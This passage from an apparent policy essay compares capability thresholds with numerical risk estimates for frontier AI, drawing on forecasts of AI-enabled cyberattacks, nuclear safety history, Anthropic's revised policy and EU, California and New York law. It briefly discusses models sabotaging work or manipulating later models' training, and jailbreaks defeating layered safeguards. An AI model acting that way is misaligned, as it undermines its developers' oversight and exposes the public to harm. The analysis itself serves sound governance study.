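| Generalists: the same | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The middle column can be checked against history. Only NotPetya did $10 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025, which suggests a yearly chance of about 6%. The generalists' estimate was close to this, and the experts' was about double. One event is too little evidence to show that the experts were wrong.

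The forecasts of total damage look much worse. WannaCry and NotPetya together did about $11 billion of damage over that period, or less than $1 billion a year, while the respondents expected at least ten times as much. Halstead and Righetti found these forecasts implausible and gave more weight to other methods. The respondents put the chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at about 0.1%. If such an attack cost $5 trillion, that chance alone would add $5 billion a year to the expected loss. Nobody can tell from 16 years of history whether 0.1% is right, but Halstead and Righetti themselves put the plausible worst case at about $150 billion.

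The groups agreed more closely on how much AI would raise the risk. Both thought it would make a $10 billion worm at least three times as likely and multiply the expected damage by between three and five. Halstead and Righetti also built a model from attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. It implied that AI would add about $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year, though with wide margins of error, and people disagreed about which attackers would be responsible. A regulator could reasonably use these estimates to decide that elite exploits deserve a test and a plan for safeguards, but not to decide whether a company was within a limit of, say, $3 billion a year.

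As with the virology test, the respondents underestimated the speed of progress. The median expert thought AI would enable elite exploits in 2031, and the median generalist in 2029. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working attacks on a set of Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, announced in April, produced them 181 times on the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti don't think the public has access to an AI that meets their condition, but they can't rule out that Mythos without safeguards would meet it. An estimate tied to a test result rather than a date remains useful when progress is faster than expected, as long as someone runs the test.

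### The case against probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. But extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and we can learn little about it from the fate of extinct animals or the effects of the industrial revolution. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory that everyone trusts. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, but nobody has such a theory for technology and politics.

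That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among expert forecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is little reason to trust their estimates of rare events, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize overestimating such events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, reliably identifying the better forecaster would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring method and around a trillion under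 another.

That result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Given 1,000 independent events that each had a true probability of 0.1%, the accurate forecaster would expect one to happen and the other would expect ten, so the outcome would usually show who was right. Forecasters are therefore easier to compare on harms with thousands of similar cases, such as attempts to hack small companies, than on epidemics. If the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic were 0.3%, the chance of having none for ten years would be 97%. If it were 1.5%, the chance would still be 86%, so a decade without an epidemic would be only weak evidence about which estimate was right.

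The argument is also weaker for narrower harms because researchers can test parts of the route to them. Experts were wrong about what novices can do in a laboratory, and could correct their beliefs after an experiment. There is no similar experiment for human extinction. But testing one step doesn't show how many people want to cause an epidemic or how far a virus would spread. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on AI and biological risk was at an early stage and often speculative, and the large trial that followed has filled only one of the gaps.

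Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also partly about legitimacy. They think a government should not impose heavy burdens on people, such as restrictions on openly available models, because of a number it can't explain. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their argument therefore counts against a regulator using risk estimates to enforce a limit, but not against a developer estimating the risk of its own model.

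The same standard is also a problem for capability thresholds. If a government restricted a model because testers could not rule out that it would help a novice, the people who lost access could ask why that possibility justified the restriction. An official could show them the test, which is easier to defend than a forecaster's hunch, but would still have to explain why the ability was likely enough to lead to harm to warrant restricting the model.

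### What happened with nuclear power

SaferAI answers doubts about its numbers by saying that nuclear engineers' first numbers were also poor. Early US regulators specified certain accidents, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and required each plant to survive them with a safety margin and backup equipment, without calculating the overall probability of a disaster. These rules were much like a capability threshold with a list of safeguards, since an engineer could check whether a plant met them without knowing how likely the accident was.

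In the 1960s, experts realised that a melted core might break through the containment building of a large reactor. Regulators could no longer argue that a meltdown would be harmless, so they had to argue that it was unlikely. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability. He planned to use fault trees and the growing records of how often parts failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a commission adviser, was persuaded but wondered whether they dared to try before they really knew how.

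The commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, and its officials also wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics of AI companies should find this motive familiar. The NRC took over reactor regulation in 1975 and that year published Rasmussen's study, which put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

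Critics attacked the study, and the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) supported the basic method but thought the study greatly understated its uncertainty. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. The campaign group WISE International quotes their complaints that the original peer review was "defective in many ways" and that the summary had "lent itself to misuse" in public debate. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the figure for overall risk as reliable.

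The electricity industry's research institute judged the study more favorably. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study probably overstated the risk and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four.

The NRC (1979) supported wider use of the method in the same statement that rejected the overall figure. About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with an ordinary loss of cooling water to the steam generators. A valve then stuck open, and operators who misunderstood what was happening reduced the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human mistakes contributed more to the danger than the large pipe rupture that the rules focused on.

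The accident seemed to support the study's ranking of dangers, but it gave little support to its estimate of the overall chance of a meltdown, which was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. US commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so the estimate implied only about a 2% chance of a meltdown in that time. The estimate may have been too low, or the industry may have been unlucky, and a single accident isn't enough to tell which.

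In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. One was that a nearby resident's risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Another applied the same percentage to cancer deaths. In 1988 the NRC asked every operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. A 1995 policy called for more use of probabilistic assessment throughout regulation, as far as the methods and data could support it. In a later booklet, the NRC describes probabilistic assessment as one of its most powerful tools for developing regulations.

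The 1995 policy treated the numbers as a complement to the fixed rules and kept "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. Two backup pumps that each fail 1% of the time will both fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated. If a flood that would disable both also happens 1 time in 1,000, the true figure is about 11 in 10,000, so an analyst who forgot the flood would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11. A rule that requires the pumps to be in separate rooms can protect against the flood even if nobody has estimated its probability.

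AI safeguards can share a weakness in the same way. If a model's training makes it refuse 99% of dangerous requests and a filter catches 99% of them, only 1 in 10,000 should get through both. But a jailbreak that disguises the request may defeat both. So developers have the same reason to keep some fixed requirements, such as tests in which outsiders attack the whole system, even after they start estimating risk.

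### Where AI differs from a reactor

Rasmussen could use records of how often valves and pumps had failed. Murray and colleagues had far less data, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. Biology has even fewer cases. An AI risk estimate therefore relies on opinion in many places where a nuclear engineer would use a measured failure rate.

Unlike valves, attackers also look for ways around a safety system. If a developer blocks one method of attack, criminals may choose another, and if attacks become more profitable, more people may attempt them. The formula with separate numbers for attackers, attempts and success leaves out these reactions unless someone builds them in. Experts who forecast the total directly can allow for them, but outsiders can't see how they did it.

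Reactors change slowly, so an estimate for one plant may remain useful for years. Engineers also had two decades to improve their methods between Rasmussen's study and the 1995 policy. AI developers release new models within months, less time than SaferAI needs for a careful round of expert estimates across all nine of its scenarios. Linking the estimates to test scores helps, since only the score has to be updated for a new model. But the link fails when models pass every test in the set, or when a new ability matters in a way the tests don't measure.

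A reactor also has much clearer boundaries as a system. Engineers know what is inside the plant and can trace how radiation would escape. The damage from an AI model depends on who uses it, what other tools they have and how well the rest of society defends itself. Two analysts may therefore disagree about what to include in the calculation before they estimate anything.

Near misses could provide some of the missing data. After the Lewis review, the NRC began to examine reactor incidents and estimate how close each had come to damaging the core, which let it learn from events far more common than meltdowns. AI companies already have comparable records of the dangerous requests they block, the accounts they ban and the jailbreaks they discover. These records would not show how many attackers avoid detection, but they could replace some guesses about how often people try to misuse models.

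## What company policies and laws now require

Neither companies nor governments have made safeguards depend on numerical risk estimates like these, but the first international promise to set thresholds for AI risk allowed it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. A footnote let companies define the thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, existing safeguards or other means, as long as someone could assess whether a model had crossed them.

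Most of the companies that later published a framework based their thresholds on capabilities. Under the Seoul wording, though, even a capability threshold marks the point where risk becomes intolerable. The companies had therefore nearly acknowledged in writing the hidden risk tolerance that SaferAI finds in their thresholds, but nobody asked them to state how much risk they would tolerate.

The signatories also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds. They promised not to develop or deploy a model, "in the extreme", if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and no outside body can enforce them.

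### Anthropic's change of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, which keeps capability thresholds but attaches fewer consequences to them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes what each threshold now requires. Only the threshold for chemical and biological weapons still triggers specific safeguards. A model that reaches it must have at least AI Safety Level 3 protections, whatever competitors do. If a model could use its access inside a company to manipulate the training of later models, Anthropic has to describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic has to pursue the relevant goals in a new public document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it says contains "no hard commitments".

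Anthropic moved many of its more demanding requirements into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. These include protecting model weights from theft by states and, for developers whose models pass certain thresholds, making a "strong argument" that they won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Under version 2.2, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could relax them if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. It now starts from weaker requirements and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

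The company also dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with what it had promised in Seoul. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, a much weaker statement than a promise to pause.

In exchange, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly more risk. It must assess the absolute (total) risk from each threat, not just the marginal risk that its models add to the risk from competitors' models. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

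Anthropic now has to assess risk regularly, not only when a test result comes close to a threshold, which is part of what critics of the trigger approach want. But it hasn't set in advance how much risk it will accept. It decides whether the benefits justify the risk after seeing the assessment, so outsiders can't check the decision against an earlier promise.

When Anthropic introduced the new policy, it said the reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But it has given its main verdicts on misaligned behaviour in words rather than numbers. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, two weeks before the new policy, it described the risk of catastrophic sabotage as very low but not negligible. Its verdict for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 was "low rather than very low".

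A reader can't compare these words with a break-even point. The filters in the earlier example are worthwhile if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A reader who takes "low" to mean 1 in 200 should want the filters, while one who takes it to mean 1 in 20,000 should not, even though both believe the same report. The reasoning behind a verdict is more useful because specialists can dispute it, as the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 did.

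### Pressure to say that a threshold is uncrossed

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said one reason for it was that the consequences of crossing a threshold had begun to distort the assessments, which should worry supporters of the trigger approach. People understood the old policy to require that the weights of models at the next levels be secure against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

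Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company, and he expected the public to gain little, because other developers would carry on. He described enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable decision.

Such pressure can affect honest people too. Suppose that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would cost a company $10 billion, and that declaring the threshold crossed would avoid this loss. If the company then only has to add filters that cost $50 million, declaring is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold is above 0.5%. If it has to pause at a cost of $5 billion, the chance has to be above 50%. An evaluator who thinks the chance is 25% would declare the threshold crossed in the first case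 and clear the model in the second, on the same test results.

Rudner would expect a more burdensome verdict to require more evidence. But here the company bears the burden that raises the standard of proof, while other people would bear most of the harm from a wrongly cleared model.

Anthropic's record fits this account fairly well. It activated the biology safeguards as a precaution once they were ready, but on February 10, 2026, it made an admittedly subjective judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the junior-researcher threshold. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year".

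The timing of the change, just as Anthropic's models seemed to be reaching the threshold, is weak evidence of bad faith. Karnofsky had been arguing for the rewrite for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 anyway, so crossing this threshold may not have burdened the company much. The timing better supports Karnofsky's claim that companies find it hard to keep a threshold once the consequences are close.

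Williams and Freund worried that, without the promise to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible signal of danger. They don't expect the same public reaction if Anthropic reports that a model's risk is unacceptable but releases it anyway. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments without publishing such reports.

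They still came to view the change more favourably than they had at first, partly because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The original 2023 policy allowed an exception for less careful competitors only in an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version. They argue that if the company had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

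Their other concern was that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. Version 3.0 required outside review only if Anthropic had removed a significant amount from a report and the model was "highly capable". To count as highly capable, a model had to be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields that could upset the balance of power between countries.

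Anthropic has since partly addressed this concern. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a report and approve the reviewers, though the Trust doesn't have to use this power.

### Whether to separate the assessment from the consequence

Aviation separates the two more completely than Anthropic does. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't ground aircraft or change the rules. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration. Federal law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. Investigators can therefore explain what went wrong without deciding who is liable, and the FAA, which can act on their findings, reads their reports.

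Anthropic both writes the risk assessment and decides whether to release the model. Removing the automatic pause takes away one reason to understate the risk, but a report of high risk would alarm customers and attract regulators even if the policy required nothing further. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" suggests that it is willing to report increased risk, though nobody knows what it would have written under the old rules.

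Separating the assessments from automatic safeguards probably makes them more honest, especially where the old safeguard was impossible to provide. It also makes them less useful to the public unless somebody else can act on them. A fixed trigger may still be better where the safeguard is affordable and ready, because there is little pressure to deny that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic kept its trigger for biology, where it already had the protections.

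### The European Union, California and New York

Governments have largely built on what companies were already doing. Karnofsky observed that regulators can require existing practices much more easily than new ones. According to Williams and Freund, company frameworks served as a foundation for three laws: the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. The EU's requirements are detailed in the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

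The table compares them with the Seoul commitments. The New York entry includes the amendments that the governor and legislature agreed to make.

| | Capability threshold | Risk estimate | Stated tolerance | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Optional | Optional | A point at which risk is "intolerable", in any form | The company |
| EU Code of Practice | Required for four named risks | Required, in numbers or words | Criteria for acceptable risk, with numbers optional | The company must if the risk is unacceptable, and the European Commission can |
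| California's SB 53 | The company must describe how it sets and tests its thresholds | Summaries of the company's assessments | None | The company, under its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | None | The company, under its own framework |

The EU comes closest to what the critics want. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and companies that sign the Code must estimate both for each major risk they identify. The estimates can be in numbers, words or a mixture. The Code's examples range from a score such as "moderate" to a grid that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. A company could therefore meet this requirement with the kind of wording Anthropic already uses.

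Companies must then explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four risks that the Code names (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control), they must define measurable tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Companies may add risk estimates to these definitions but may not use them in place of capabilities. They must also explain why their tiers keep each risk, and all the risks together, at an acceptable level.

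This is close to the compromise Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed, in which a judgment about risk supports a capability threshold. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that work less well than expected. The first two are the quantities $e$ and $g$ in the earlier formula for a trigger with a margin. The Code gives no figure for the size of the margin.

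A signatory to the Code may develop or release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Anthropic signed, so in Europe it can't fully separate its risk assessment from the consequences. Its own policy would allow it to report an unacceptable risk and carry on, but the Code would require it to stop, or to reduce the risk before continuing. The Code therefore restores the pressure that Karnofsky wanted to remove, because the company still writes the criteria and applies them.

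Under the EU rules, by contrast, someone outside the company can respond. Signatories must send their reasoning to the EU's AI Office, and the AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 the Act has also allowed fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still assess and reduce major risks under the Act.

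California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for those capabilities, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The law doesn't specify what the thresholds should be.

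The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It sets numerical thresholds for the severity of the harm but not for its probability. These thresholds determine which risks a company has to write about. A company could disclose a large risk of killing more than 50 people, explain its safeguards and release the model without breaking this part of the law.

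Companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Williams and Freund think the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports are broadly consistent with these duties and with the reports that the EU Code requires. Other large developers therefore have to produce some of the same information, though it may go only to officials.

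A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so its voluntary triggers are binding for as long as it keeps them. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fines give companies a reason to promise less in the document the law covers. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can publish more ambitious goals elsewhere.

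The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should discourage companies from claiming that a dangerous model is safe, but it could also discourage them from giving numerical estimates, because an estimate of 0.01% is easier to prove wrong than a description of the risk as "low". An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this problem. The effect of such provisions will depend heavily on how officials apply them. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

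New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

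The abandoned ban would have led courts to consider the probability of harm. American judges often decide whether someone took an unreasonable risk with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Under that test, the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. This is the same as the break-even rule for the filters when the precaution always works. A developer could not have defended itself in court by saying that its policy was about capabilities and that it had never considered the probability of harm. But courts can weigh these factors without calculating them, so the ban would not necessarily have produced numerical risk estimates.

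The EU Code has already influenced company policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section called "Systemic risk acceptance determination" and tiers for the four risks the Code names. One of these is harmful manipulation, which the Code brought back into OpenAI's policies after the company had removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks in its Preparedness Framework.

Following the rules does not guarantee safety. In November 2025, METR published a sample framework that draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

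### Hazard levels set by government

In all these systems, companies choose most of their own thresholds. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the US government set them instead. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, released the plan on November 17, according to Targeted News Service. The national standards institute, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them.

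Kelly's proposal also uses the trigger approach, but the companies would not write the rules themselves. Federal examiners based inside the companies would test whether the safeguards matched each model's level, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. Nobody would have to state a probability of harm or a risk tolerance. Kelly does ask for documented risk assessments for high-risk military and intelligence work, where contractors would also have to disclose known risks and could face penalties for concealing them.

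Kelly models his plan on nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, which support it to different degrees. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the effects of an uncontrolled release could reach. It can leave out the probability of a release at this stage because physicists can calculate the dose a given quantity of material would deliver. Nobody can make a similar calculation of deaths from an AI model's score on a virology evaluation.

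Laboratory biosafety levels are a closer match for AI, and Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels loosely on them. But under the US guidelines, laboratories should assess the risk of the particular organism and procedure before they choose a level. Agencies that set AI hazard levels would need to make a similar assessment at least once for each level, or they could repeat the companies' mistakes about which capabilities matter.

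Under the plan, government agencies wouldn't lose sales by declaring a model dangerous, and a common scale would hold companies to similar requirements for the same ability. The agencies would have to test the levels against real incidents, which could show whether the scale predicted anything. But developers could release several new models in six months, and the agencies would face the same shortage of good tests.

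*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three bills in Congress that would create stronger powers. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, which Transformer describes as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and let the commerce secretary block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

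The SAFE draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. This is a different kind of trigger, because a company might have to slow down before any of its models reached a dangerous level. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not apply for 18 months.

A power to block "unacceptably dangerous" models does not specify how much danger is acceptable. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, treats this as a separate problem. The first of the ten gaps it discusses in the UK's approach to AI safety is the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks", ahead of powers to examine models or stop their release.

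US federal policy currently rests on a voluntary agreement. Six AI companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino, 2026). Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu, 2026).

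The companies have committed to minimum standards for oversight by January 31, 2027, according to a White House statement reported in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Those standards did not exist in early December 2026, so it was unclear whether they would include capability thresholds, risk estimates or neither. The deadline for hiring outside auditors is December 31, 2026. Until the standards exist, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own policy but has no common minimum to compare that policy with.
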